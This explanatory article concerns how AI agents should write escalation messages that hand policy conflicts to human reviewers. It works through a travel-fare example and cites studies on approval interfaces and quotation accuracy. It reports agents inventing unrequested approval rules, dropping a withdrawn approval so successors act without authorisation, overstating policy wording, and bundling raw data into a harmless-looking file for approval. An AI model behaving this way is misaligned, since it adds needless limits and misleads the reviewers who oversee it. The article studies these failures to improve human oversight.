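# How AI agents should frame a policy conflict when handing it to a human reviewer

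## What happens when an AI agent hands a policy conflict to a person?

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions as well as writing text. Today it usually has a large language model at its core. The definition in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post from the intergovernmental economic organisation OECD, covers systems that "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy" and use tools when a goal requires them. A tool is any software the agent can operate, such as a flight search or a payment form.

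An AI agent's autonomy usually has a limit. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, set its minimum for inclusion at systems that can do most tasks alone but still rely on their principal (the person or organisation they work for) for critical decisions. One such decision can be how to resolve a policy conflict, in which an organisation's written policies, or two defensible readings of one policy, call for different actions. The agent may pass the conflict to a reviewer, a person with authority to decide, in an escalation message that hands over the decision and gives the information needed to make it.

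### How an agent comes to work under written policies

Agents that book flights, change orders or request payments for a company must follow that company's rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes these rules as a multi-page rulebook of things the agent must check, offer or confirm before each action. A model cannot know these rules from its general training. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model can write a reasonable reply to a customer and still offer the remedies in the wrong order or skip an internal escalation rule. Agents can also fail when they have the policy text. In one of that paper's tests, which covered three set-ups, the agents retrieved the current policy in 89 of 90 trials but completed the task correctly in 53.

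An agent receives its rules through several channels. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) lists policy documents, business rules and the system prompt, which is the standing set of instructions a developer gives the model before it starts work. Much of this text was written with human readers in mind. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) notes that such policies work well enough in typical cases, and that employees handle unusual ones by drawing on their knowledge of the institution and asking a supervisor. An agent that finds two incompatible rules has to put into its escalation message what an employee would explain to a supervisor in conversation.

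### Stopping, asking, waiting, acting

Something first has to make the agent stop. UiPath's *Escalations* describes software in which the developer states in plain words when to escalate, and the agent judges whether a case fits. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the manual for a toolkit for building agents, describes a more mechanical trigger in which the developer lists the actions that need review and the software halts the agent whenever it attempts one. The first method suits policy conflicts better. Booking a fare, for example, is a routine action, and the booking command doesn't show that two documents require different fares.

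In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, an agent facing a policy conflict declares that it abstains and selects the category "policy_conflict". The coordinating software then logs the abstention and opens an escalation to a suitable person or group. The label distinguishes a deliberate choice not to decide from a crash, a timeout or silence.

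The next step is to choose who receives the case. UiPath lets a developer name one person, rotate cases through a group, send each case to whoever has the fewest open tasks, or let the agent choose. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that an escalation cannot end in an accountable verdict if nobody can name the owner of the decision. If HR owns one of the conflicting documents and Finance owns the other, the choice of which department receives the question may largely determine the answer.

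The agent then writes the request for the reviewer. UiPath's developers define a form and describe each field, and the agent fills in the fields from what it knows of the case. LangChain's default message contains only a line saying that an action awaits approval, the name of the tool, and the exact values the agent proposes to send to it. That is adequate for a request to delete some rows, but it is a poor fit for a policy conflict, because a conflict has at least two candidate actions and an agent that asks for approval of one has already chosen between them.

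The software saves the agent's state when it hands a conflict to a person. According to Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a worked example from a maker of workflow software, the agent can then wait for hours, days or indefinitely without using any computing power. Prices may change and deadlines may pass in the meantime, so someone has to decide in advance what happens if no one replies. Temporal's example cancels the action if no reply arrives within five minutes. Shahid and colleagues provide for short questions with fixed options, a deadline and a default that applies if the deadline passes.

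Finally, the agent acts on the reviewer's reply. In LangChain's scheme, the reviewer can approve the action, edit it, reject it with a reason, or answer a question in free text. In UiPath's, the developer specifies in advance whether each possible outcome lets the agent continue or ends its run. UiPath's software can also store a resolution and apply it to comparable cases without asking again, and *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a seminar-organising assistant that keeps a person's answers as policies for later use. A single answer, even a hasty one, can therefore decide many later cases that no person reviews.

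### Four kinds of policy conflict

The simplest kind of policy conflict is a contradiction between documents, such as a privacy policy that requires staff to delete visitor records after 30 days and an audit policy that requires them to keep the same records for a year. A single document can also contradict itself. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) gives the example of a text that sets a probationary period of 90 days in its first section and 60 days for part-time employees in its seventh. The system in that paper keeps both figures, cites where each came from and leaves the decision to a human reviewer. Many readers would take the second figure as an exception for part-time employees, though, so whether a contradiction exists can depend on how one reads the text.

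A single clause is enough to create an ambiguity if it supports different conclusions. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Amazon accepting returns of items in "unused condition". It is unclear whether a customer who has worn a pair of shoes once around the living room has used them.

A gap is a case that no rule covers. In DoubleAgents, a speaker asks to give a talk by video call, and no policy deals with remote talks. A gap alone does not put two rules in conflict, but it becomes a policy conflict when people can extend the surrounding rules in two different ways. For example, the airline policy that Cao examined forbids changes to the cheapest tickets but has no rule on whether an agent may cancel such a ticket and book a new one. People could read this as two permitted steps or as steps that together amount to a forbidden change.

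When one of the policies is an outdated version, the conflict comes from the filing system. *CAGE-1* (2026) describes an HR agent that retrieves an old page on leave while a stricter rule applies at the employee's location. The agent should follow the current rule and disregard the old page. If the manager still wants an exception, that request goes to a person.

The kind of conflict matters because different kinds need different remedies. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), a study of language models that answer questions from search results, makes this argument about conflicting sources in general. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on company records, separates conflicts between sources from conflicts between successive revisions. A conflict between revisions is resolved once someone establishes which one is in force, but checking dates won't resolve a contradiction between two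 documents that are both in force.

### Answers to find and decisions to make

Within each of the four kinds, some conflicts already have a correct answer and others do not, and this matters more than the kind of conflict for what the message should contain. Some organisations write precedence clauses, sentences that rank one document above another ("where this notice conflicts with earlier travel rules, this notice applies"). If such a clause covers the case, it gives the correct answer, which the reviewer can get right or wrong, and an agent that missed the clause has not searched well enough. If no clause, earlier ruling or known intention settles the conflict, there is no correct answer yet and the reviewer has to make a new decision.

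Researchers have built each assumption into their work. Choi and colleagues treat a policy as a function that takes a situation σ and an action *a* and returns "permit" or "deny". They posit two such functions, the policy as written (π_spec) and the policy that the organisation really requires (π_req), and define the gap between them as the set of cases in which the two differ:

Gap = {(σ, *a*) : π_spec(σ, *a*) ≠ π_req(σ, *a*)}

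The definition works only if π_req exists, meaning there is a fact about what the organisation requires in every case. Borkakoty and colleagues assume the opposite. Each of their return requests comes with at least two plausible outcomes, and by construction none is uniquely correct.

The two views disagree about one clause in a widely used test of customer-service agents. The test's airline policy lets the agent offer a certificate to a passenger who complains of a delay "and wants to change or cancel the reservation". Suppose a passenger complains but wants no change. Choi and colleagues think the airline meant to compensate anyone with a delay, so they treat the clause as a drafting mistake and the question as having a right answer. Cao considers both readings defensible and regards the test's official answer as one annotator's choice between them. Cao seems to be right, at least for a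 test, because there is no actual airline whose intentions anyone could look up. In a real company, someone with authority might already have settled the point, and the agent or the reviewer could find that out. If no one had, further reading would not produce an answer.

This limits what an answer key can measure. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests agents on 2,400 institutional requests, each with one correct label out of cooperate, refuse and escalate. That is a sensible way to study whether an agent should escalate, but it does not grade what the agent would then write to the reviewer. When the reviewer has a new decision to make, there is also no answer key for that decision. We can still ask whether the reviewer had the relevant facts, and whether wording the same facts differently would have led to a different decision.

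### The travel case

In a fictional example, a company's AI travel agent must book a trip that has a 40% chance of being cancelled. The 2024 HR travel policy reads, "Book a refundable fare when a trip may be cancelled." A March 2026 Finance notice reads, "Book the lowest available fare." Neither document specifies which takes precedence. A non-refundable ticket costs $410, and a fully refundable one costs $690. The fare hold ends at 17:00.

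It is tempting to let cost decide. If the refundable ticket returns the whole price on cancellation and the other returns nothing, the sums are short:

| Fare | Trip goes ahead (60%) | Trip cancelled (40%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable | $410 | $410 | $410 |
| Refundable | $690 | $0 | 0.6 × $690 = $414 |

At a 40% risk of cancellation, the non-refundable fare is $4 cheaper on average, which is too small a difference to base a decision on. The two fares break even at a risk of about 40.6%, so at 41% the refundable fare is cheaper, at about $407. Hardly anyone can estimate the chance that a business trip will be cancelled to within a percentage point.

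A larger difference would not settle this either, because neither document requires staff to minimise expected cost. The HR rule is about whether the booking can be cancelled, and the Finance rule, on its most natural reading, is about the price at booking. The reviewer has to choose which concern takes priority, and either choice may look foolish afterwards, because the company could pay $280 extra for flexibility nobody used or lose $410 on an empty seat.

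The decision can also affect more than $4. If the agent stores the reply and reuses it, the reviewer has in effect made a rule for every trip that may be cancelled, which is nearly every trip. At the same fares and a 10% risk of cancellation, the refundable ticket has an expected cost of $621, compared with $410 for the nonrefundable one. At a 70% risk, the refundable ticket's expected cost falls to $207, about half that of the nonrefundable ticket.

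The Finance notice is newer than the HR policy, but that does not settle the conflict, because the notice comes from another department and does not revise the policy. Both documents are in force, and they contradict each other. Someone could reasonably argue that the newer instruction should win, or that the HR rule should because it specifically addresses cancellable trips. The company has not adopted either principle as a rule, so the reviewer has to decide.

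The reviewer will decide mainly from the agent's account. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the human approver receives a summary of the agent's plan and the agent waits for a yes or a no. The reviewer in the travel case could read both documents in full, but 17:00 is approaching and there is other work to do. So the agent's choices about which documents to search, which sentences to copy and whether to mention the 40% largely determine what the reviewer knows. If the Finance notice did have a precedence clause, but on a page the agent never opened, the reviewer would be weighing a question the company had already answered, and nothing in the message would show that.

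## What facts does the reviewer need?

The factual part of an escalation message covers everything except the policy text and the argument about its meaning. It should let someone who hasn't followed the agent's work understand the case and see which outcomes are still possible. It should include the decision, the reason the agent stopped, the facts and their sources, the facts it could not establish, the steps it has already taken, the consequences of each outcome, the deadline, what happens if nobody replies, and the replies the reviewer can give.

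### What goes wrong when something is missing

The agent should open its message with the question the reviewer needs to decide, in one sentence, such as "Should the company buy a refundable or a non-refundable ticket for this trip?" Otherwise, the reviewer has to work out the question from the background and may answer a different one. A manager who reads two paragraphs about a trip that might not happen could reply "fine, go ahead" to approve the trip, and the agent still wouldn't know which ticket to buy.

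An agent may stop because two policies conflict, a payment needs a signature, a tool has failed, or the agent has low confidence in its reading of a clear rule. A reviewer who doesn't know the reason may treat the travel case as a routine payment and check only whether the budget covers $690. The "policy_conflict" label in CHAP, the draft standard by Shahid and colleagues, would help prevent that mistake if the message displayed it.

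*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes more detailed rules for what software should do when an agent needs a human decision. Every request must include a code for why the agent stopped. One of the ten codes covers conflicts between the laws of different countries, and a request with that code must include the text of each conflicting requirement. No code covers a conflict between two policies of the same organisation. Unless developers added such a code, an agent in the travel case would probably have to use the code for its own uncertainty, and the field for the conflicting texts would stay empty.

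Neither proposal is an established standard. Shahid and colleagues advise anyone who needs stability to wait for version 1.0 of CHAP. Sato's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Internet-Drafts have no formal standing, and under the task force's notice, people may cite them only as "work in progress". Sato's expires on 10 December 2026.

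Each fact in the message needs a source, and a fact that can change also needs a time. A price of $410 at 14:10 may be out of date by 16:30. In the travel case, the source matters most for the 40% risk of cancellation, which could be the traveller's guess, the client's estimate or a number the agent worked out from past trips. The reviewer should trust these to different degrees but can't tell which one it is from the figure alone.

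*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lists data sources among the things a reviewer must be able to see. AWS warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers see only the proposed action, but that a raw log can be too long for anyone to read. To address both problems, it recommends storing the whole record where the reviewer can open it and highlighting the key factors.

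An agent can easily leave out the facts it looked for and failed to find. Suppose it could not find out whether the airline gives credit for a cancelled non-refundable ticket. A $100 credit would lower that ticket's expected cost from $410 to $370, and the $4 gap between the two fares would grow to $44. A reviewer who knows this fact is missing can phone the airline. Otherwise, the reviewer will probably assume the ticket is worth nothing after cancellation.

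The message should also list where the agent searched for a precedence clause, because finding none in two documents is a much weaker result than finding none anywhere. Sato's request format has a field for the agent's confidence level, but a reviewer can't tell from a confidence of 0.6 which fact is missing.

The agent's earlier actions limit the reviewer's options. If it has bought the cheaper ticket, the reviewer must decide whether to give up $410. If it has only told the traveller to expect a flexible ticket, the reviewer can still choose either fare, but someone may have to write an awkward email. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* calls for the execution history, a description of the action, the agent's reasoning and an impact assessment. Under Sato's rules, the agent cannot change the booking or other record in question while the decision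 is pending, so the account of its steps stays accurate however late the reviewer opens it.

For a policy conflict, the reviewer needs an impact assessment of every outcome, including doing nothing, not just of one proposed action. The company can get its money back only if it buys the refundable ticket, and once the hold ends it may be unable to buy either ticket at today's price. Sato's draft has a good model for this, although it applies only when an agent is running short of budget. In that case, the draft says the request must list every way forward, with its cost and whether it is feasible.

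In Sato's example, an agent has 45,000 tokens left (tokens are the fragments of text providers count to measure model use) and needs 95,000 to research a subject, write a report and email clients. The reviewer can have the agent do only the research for 40,000 tokens, pay for a larger allowance, or wait seven hours for the budget to reset. The request in this example must also recommend an option, though an agent could list the costs without doing so.

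The list should make clear which outcomes the agent can carry out. Under Sato's rules, a reviewer's approval does not override the organisation's automated policy checks. If Finance had programmed its notice into those checks, the software would block the purchase of the refundable fare even if a reviewer chose it.

The agent should give the deadline and its cause. The fare hold ends at 17:00 and booking takes a few minutes, so the reviewer has until about 16:55. A reviewer who knows that the airline set the limit could ask it for an extension.

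The reviewer also needs to know what will happen if nobody replies. AWS describes blocking the operation as the typical fallback. Sato's draft requires the organisation to decide the result in advance. Normally an unanswered request passes to the next person on a list, and if nobody on the list answers, the draft recommends suspending the work. Blocking is a sensible rule for a request to delete data, because waiting leaves the data intact. In the travel case, blocking means the hold ends, the traveller has no ticket and the company may pay more for one later. Sato's definitions of the request's fields include the time limit but not the result of missing it, which is in the system's settings. The message should also state that result, particularly because the choice of default can influence a busy reviewer.

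The possible replies should include more than the two fares. The reviewer may want neither, perhaps because the traveller could join by video, or may think Finance should decide what its own notice means. If the agent offers only the two fares, the reviewer will probably pick one even though they wanted to give a different answer.

Shahid and colleagues describe a refund case in which an agent suggests a credit for a customer. The reviewer changes the amount and records the reason as a goodwill adjustment. The new amount is high enough to require a second reviewer.

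Sato's draft would allow much of this. The reviewer can approve, approve with conditions, name a different action, stop the agent, or ask once for more time. But no reply sends the case to the policy's owner. A reviewer who wanted Finance to decide would have to let the time limit expire, and the request would reach Finance only if Finance were next on the list.

The AWS guidance and Sato's draft cover most of the nine items between them:

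| Item | AWS | Sato |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Proposed action | Requested action, if the agent declared one |
| Why the agent stopped | Agent's reasoning | Reason code with details |
| Facts and sources | Relevant data sources | Summary of the current state; sources for some reason codes only |
| Facts not established | Not listed | Confidence level only |
| Steps already taken | Execution history | Summary of the current state |
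| Consequences | Potential consequences | Actions that approval would allow; full options for budget shortages only |
| Deadline | Time limit in the workflow | Time limit in the request |
| No reply | Typically block | Next person on the list, then normally suspend |
| Possible replies | Mainly approve or deny | Approve, add conditions, redirect, stop, ask for time |

Both start from a single action that needs approval, which explains why their lists include so little about alternatives. The lists are based on engineering judgement rather than experiments with reviewers.

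### Do more facts lead to better decisions?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how the contents of an approval prompt affect the person reading it. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an external auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so to spot the problem the reviewer needs to know what the user asked for and where the file's contents came from.

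The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions and half were legitimate.

The short prompt described the action in a few words, and the detailed prompt added the exact values the agent would use. The log added the user's original instructions and a full list of events in time order. The organised view contained the same facts as the log but put the instructions first, highlighted the relevant events and connected them in one statement above the buttons. For the invoices, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer had to judge whether that broke the instructions.

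| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Organised view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short prompt and the log. Hossain and colleagues give no margin of error, but a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent puts the drop between about 10 and 35 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

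The detailed prompt is close to what some products show by default. For example, a built-in AWS confirmation feature passes on a function's name and values for a yes or no. With about that much information, the volunteers approved 43.3% of the requests they should have refused.

The log added the user's instructions and the history of events together, so the study can't show which of them helped. This makes the result less useful for designing escalation messages, where the instructions correspond to the policy text and the history to the facts of the case.

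Rearranging the same facts had a smaller and less certain effect. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the organised view. After adjusting for differences between tasks, scenarios and volunteers, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the organised view lowered the rate of unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, which means that, given the statistical model, the true change has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Organising the facts may therefore have prevented many unsafe approvals, prevented none, or caused a few.

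The gain in speed is a little clearer, at about 5.4 seconds per decision (interval 0.1 to 11.0). Where a violation depended on several linked steps, the organised view made no difference, and both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and did not register it in advance.

More information also had drawbacks. Volunteers took more than twice as long with the log as with the short prompt, and they rated the workload higher, averaging 44.3 on a standard questionnaire instead of 27.3. Between the short prompt and the organised view, legitimate approvals fell by 7 out of 120 and unsafe ones by 37 out of 120. That trade-off looks good partly because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which is probably a far larger share than in most workplaces. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and the same rates held, the organised view would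 prevent about 31 unsafe approvals in every 10,000 requests and block about 580 more legitimate ones. This is a reason to keep routine approval requests short, but it matters less for a policy conflict, which the reviewer has to think about anyway.

The results apply only partly to policy conflicts. Each request in the study had a right answer, because it either broke the user's instructions or did not. A conflict that no clause or ruling settles has no right answer yet, so the comprehension scores are more relevant here than the approval rates.

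The organised view also drew correct facts from a record the agent could not alter. In an escalation message, the agent writes the account itself, and a confident but mistaken summary could mislead a reviewer who would have found the truth in a log. Hossain and colleagues raise this danger but did not test it. They propose linking every claim to its evidence and showing any gaps in that evidence.

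### Putting the facts in order

Hospitals have studied how to arrange facts for someone who must act on them quickly. Staff use a format called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) for urgent phone calls and patient handovers. *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a call to a doctor. The caller says that Mr Lakewood is having trouble breathing (situation). He is 54, has chronic lung disease and has suddenly got worse (background). The caller reports no breath sounds on the right side of his chest and suspects a collapsed lung (assessment). The caller then recommends that the doctor come at once and says that the patient probably needs a chest tube (recommendation).

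In an SBAR escalation message, the situation would be the decision, the deadline and the reason the agent stopped. The background would be the facts and the steps already taken, and the assessment would cover the competing readings. SBAR ends with a recommendation partly to encourage junior staff to speak up to senior staff, which hardly applies to software. The format has no separate place for facts the caller could not establish.

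Müller and colleagues reviewed 11 studies that measured what happened to patients after staff adopted SBAR. Of 26 outcomes, eight improved significantly, 11 improved without a statistical test, six did not change significantly and one got worse. They rated nine of the studies weak. They found the evidence most encouraging for phone calls. A phone call is more like an escalation than a change of shift is, because the caller knows the case and the person called has the authority to act. The only study they rated strong, a randomised trial of calls about blood-thinning drugs in nursing homes, found a significant improvement.

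*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a later review of handovers within hospital units by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, rates the certainty that SBAR improves patients' outcomes as low. It includes a German trial in seven intensive-care wards with 1,038 admissions. Doctors used a tablet checklist based on SBAR in some periods and an unrelated checklist in others, and the trial found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions. The agency's version of the review reports better organ-failure scores in the first 24 hours with the SBAR checklist, but the journal version, *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025), reports worse ones.

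The evidence is stronger for I-PASS, a format in which the sender gives the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of actions and plans for what might go wrong, and the receiver then repeats the main points. When nine paediatric training programmes adopted it, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. The staff also had workshops, role play and feedback from observers, so we can't attribute the drop to the format alone. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality notes that neither of the two randomised trials of I-PASS found a significant effect on patients' outcomes, although many of the measures, such as length of stay, were not very sensitive to handover errors.

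An agent could borrow the last step of I-PASS by stating, before it acts, what it thinks the reviewer decided. This takes one line of text and would catch a misunderstanding if the reviewer's "go ahead" approved the trip but not the fare. The hospital evidence doesn't show that a fixed order will improve decisions about policy conflicts, but a fixed order is still worth using because it takes almost no effort and makes a missing item easier to notice.

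### The factual part of the travel message

With a few invented details, such as the source of the 40% and the places the agent searched, the factual part of the travel message could read as follows:

> The agent needs a decision by 16:55 today on whether the company should buy a refundable or a non-refundable ticket for this trip. The 2024 HR travel policy and the March 2026 Finance notice require different fares, and neither specifies which takes precedence. [Text of both policies] The agent searched the HR and Finance policy pages for a precedence rule or an earlier ruling and found neither. It did not search email. At 14:10 the airline's website listed the refundable ticket at $690 and the non-refundable ticket at $410. If the company cancels, the airline returns the full price of the refundable ticket but no cash for the non-refundable one. The traveller's trip request gives a 40% chance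 of cancellation. The agent has not established the basis for that figure, whether the airline gives credit for a cancelled non-refundable ticket, or what either ticket will cost after 17:00. It has placed both fares on hold until 17:00 and bought nothing. If nobody replies, it will buy nothing, the hold will end and the traveller will have no ticket. You can choose either ticket, reject both and say what to do instead, ask for more information, or send the question to HR and Finance, which own the policies but may not answer before the hold ends. Your reply will apply to this trip only.

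The message leaves out the expected costs of $410 and $414. Those figures depend on an unexplained 40% and on the assumption that the airline gives no credit. A reviewer who wants an average can work it out from the prices and the risk.

One sentence limits the reply to this trip because a reviewer with 20 minutes left may be willing to choose a fare for one traveller but not to have the software reuse the answer for everyone else. The brackets are for the exact words of both policies, because the reviewer can't judge whether they conflict from the agent's description alone.

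## How should the policy text be quoted?

The agent should copy exactly the words in each policy that tell staff what to do and when to do it, because a paraphrase can change the answer. Suppose the agent writes that HR requires a refundable fare "when a trip is likely to be cancelled", but the real rule covers any trip that *may* be cancelled. This trip has a 40% risk of cancellation, so the HR rule applies to it, but the paraphrase excludes it and hides the conflict. Replacing "refundable fare" with "flexible fare" would also change the rule, because some flexible tickets let the traveller change the date but don't return the money. The reviewer couldn't spot either change without opening the policy.

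### A true quotation can still mislead

An exact quotation can do the same damage if it stops too early. Suppose the message contains these two lines:

> HR travel policy (2024): "Book a refundable fare"
>
> Finance notice (March 2026): "Book the lowest available fare."

The agent quotes the documents accurately but leaves out "when a trip may be cancelled", so the HR rule seems to apply to every trip. Refundable fares usually cost more, so the two rules would then clash on nearly every booking. The reviewer would naturally conclude that Finance had replaced the old rule, and the company would buy the $410 ticket. The omission removes the main argument for the $690 ticket, which is that the full HR rule looks like a special rule for uncertain trips and can coexist with a general instruction to book cheaply.

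The agent should therefore quote whole sentences, without an ellipsis. Even a whole sentence can depend on text elsewhere in the document, and three kinds of text matter most:

- **Definitions.** If the Finance notice defined an "available fare" as one that the travel policy allows, the lowest available fare for this trip would be the cheapest refundable one, and there would be no conflict.
- **Exceptions.** If the last page of the HR policy exempted domestic trips and this trip was domestic, only the Finance rule would apply.
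- **Precedence clauses.** One of these could settle the matter, so it should come first.

The message should quote enough of the policy that someone who reads only the quoted text would reach the same view of what the policy requires in this case as someone who reads the whole document.

The agent may misjudge this, so the reviewer needs a way to check. Each quotation should come with a link and the document's title, version, effective date and owner. The version and date help the reviewer notice an outdated document. The owner is the department that can explain what the rule means. The link should open the version the agent read, at the right clause. If it opened the current version instead, HR could later edit the page and nobody could see which words the reviewer had relied on.

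### When agents add rules

An agent that describes rules in its own words can also produce a rule that doesn't exist. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured how often this happens in handoff summaries. Because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, an agent on a long job summarises its progress, the software discards most of the history, and a new run of the model continues from the summary. Agents write these summaries for the new run, and often no person reads them, so the study is indirect evidence about escalation messages. The study is still relevant because both kinds of text tell a reader who hasn't seen the original record what the rules allow.

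Chu built synthetic office tasks, such as merging duplicate customer records and publishing reports, and gave each one a permission ledger. The ledger lists whether each action is allowed, forbidden, or requires confirmation from a named person. A separate log records events such as a manager withdrawing an approval. Together, they show what the agent was allowed to do when it wrote its summary, without relying on anything the model wrote.

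A program flagged sentences that might misstate a permission, and two copies of a Claude model read every summary that contained one. Chu counted a summary only if both copies found an unsupported statement. The table gives the results for two small models with publicly downloadable weights, on tasks Chu had not used to develop the method.

| Model | Summaries | Unsupported restriction | Unsupported authorisation |
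|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 13 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 26 (2.4%) | 14 (1.3%) |

In one of the study's restrictions, the summary included an instruction for the successor to request approval before publishing a draft on an internal wiki, although the agent could publish there freely under the ledger. In one of the authorisations, Ben Mehta had approved renaming a folder and withdrawn his approval two steps later. The summary included the approval but not the withdrawal, which is the same fault as quoting half of the HR rule.

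The true rates may be higher, because the Claude copies read only flagged summaries. Chu read 60 items from a related set, and 12 that the copies had not confirmed seemed to contain unsupported statements.

Chu also tested whether these statements change what the successor does. Chu restored each task to the moment of the handoff, then ran the successor four times with the original summary and four times with neutral filler in place of the unsupported sentences. For restrictions, the test Chu had specified in advance found no significant effect. Successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and in 119 of 148 with the filler (p = 0.58).

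After seeing this result, Chu planned a follow-up, which found a drop from 121 to 106 of 156 runs (p = 0.027). But the drop came mostly from one model and was no longer statistically significant when Chu left out either of two groups of tasks. False approvals may matter more. Replacing them with filler cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, although Chu chose to pool those runs only after seeing the data.

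The most useful result for anyone writing an agent's instructions is that changing one sentence of the system prompt reduced unsupported restrictions in summaries. The original sentence was "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one telling the agent that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user have asked for it. The share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on the others. Agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before (on the other tasks, in 2,205 of 3,840 runs with the old sentence and 2,199 of 3,840 with the new one).

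The new sentence worked in a setting where the rules or the user's request named every required approval. In a company with unwritten requirements, it might stop an agent from asking when it should.

The developer of an escalation system could adapt this by telling the agent to quote the policy sentence that creates a requirement whenever it states one. Chu didn't test that instruction, but it would at least make an invented rule easy to notice, because the agent would have no sentence to quote.

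### How accurately do models quote?

A rule that requires exact quotation is only useful if models can follow it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 medical questions and relevant sections of four guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They told each model to attach a short, exact quotation to every claim in its answer. A program then searched for each quotation in the section the model had cited, ignoring formatting differences.

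Eleven models copied the text correctly in 94.5% to 100% of their quotations. The other three, all small models, did so in 66.2% to 78.8%. A company that uses a small model therefore has more reason to check the model's quotations.

Models were much worse at choosing enough text to quote than at copying it. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations supported every detail of only 37.1% of them. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3% for full support. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose, not the week.

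The missing text was usually in the sections Claude Opus 5 had read. When Zhang and colleagues searched those sections, they found enough of it to raise the model's share of fully supported claims to 85.1%.

Some answers also overstated the strength of a recommendation, for example by turning "should" into "must". In a policy conflict, that change could decide whether the reviewer has any discretion. This kind of overstatement was the main fault in roughly 2% to 8% of the claims that had an exact quotation, depending on the model. The figures are approximate because a language model made these judgements.

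When Zhang and colleagues asked for a passage that supported every point of the claim, instead of a short passage, the share of quoted claims with full support rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points, and the quotations were about 27% longer. Developers should therefore ask an agent for a complete quotation rather than a brief one.

These were favourable conditions, because the researchers supplied the relevant sections and wrote questions that the guidelines could answer. An agent with a policy conflict has to find the right documents first.

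A developer could run a similar check on escalation messages, but it would accept "Book a refundable fare" because those four words appear in the HR policy. The check used by Zhang and colleagues also accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle, where an exception could be left out. A better check would confirm that each quotation begins and ends where the policy sentence does. Better still, the agent could select a sentence and the software could copy it into the message, so that the model never retypes the policy.

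The software should also supply the document details, because a model can copy a sentence perfectly and credit it to the wrong document. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes a research tool, built on a Claude model, for searching the archives of tobacco, chemical and fossil fuel companies. A script checks each quotation against the source. In the developers' own test, Claude Sonnet 5 without the tool's safeguards credited real quotations to the wrong document 5.1% of the time with a light load of documents and 9.2% with a heavy one. With the safeguards, the rates were 0.5% and 0.6%. When the model had neither safeguards nor documents, 65% of its responses contained quotations the developers could not verify, so an agent should never quote a policy from memory.

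Section numbers are also easy to get wrong. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tests whether models can identify articles of Saudi Arabia's data protection law and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. One model, gpt-oss-120b, had a fabrication rate of 24% over 153 answers, even though the prompt allowed it to reply that it was unsure. Its fabrications could include real but irrelevant articles, nonexistent articles and a repealed article. A company's document system already holds each policy's title, version, date and owner, so a model doesn't need to write them.

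### Will the reviewer read it all?

The message should give the operative sentence first, followed by any definition, exception or precedence clause that affects the case. The rest of the clause can be linked. Length isn't a problem in the travel case, where the two operative sentences total 15 words. In a long handbook, though, the clause around a rule can fill a page, which could overwhelm a busy reviewer. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues found the fullest record more work to read.

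That works only if people click when they need to. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 208 crowdworkers who used an AI fact-checking system. Each participant saw eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, the screen showed the system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the evidence. The participant then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

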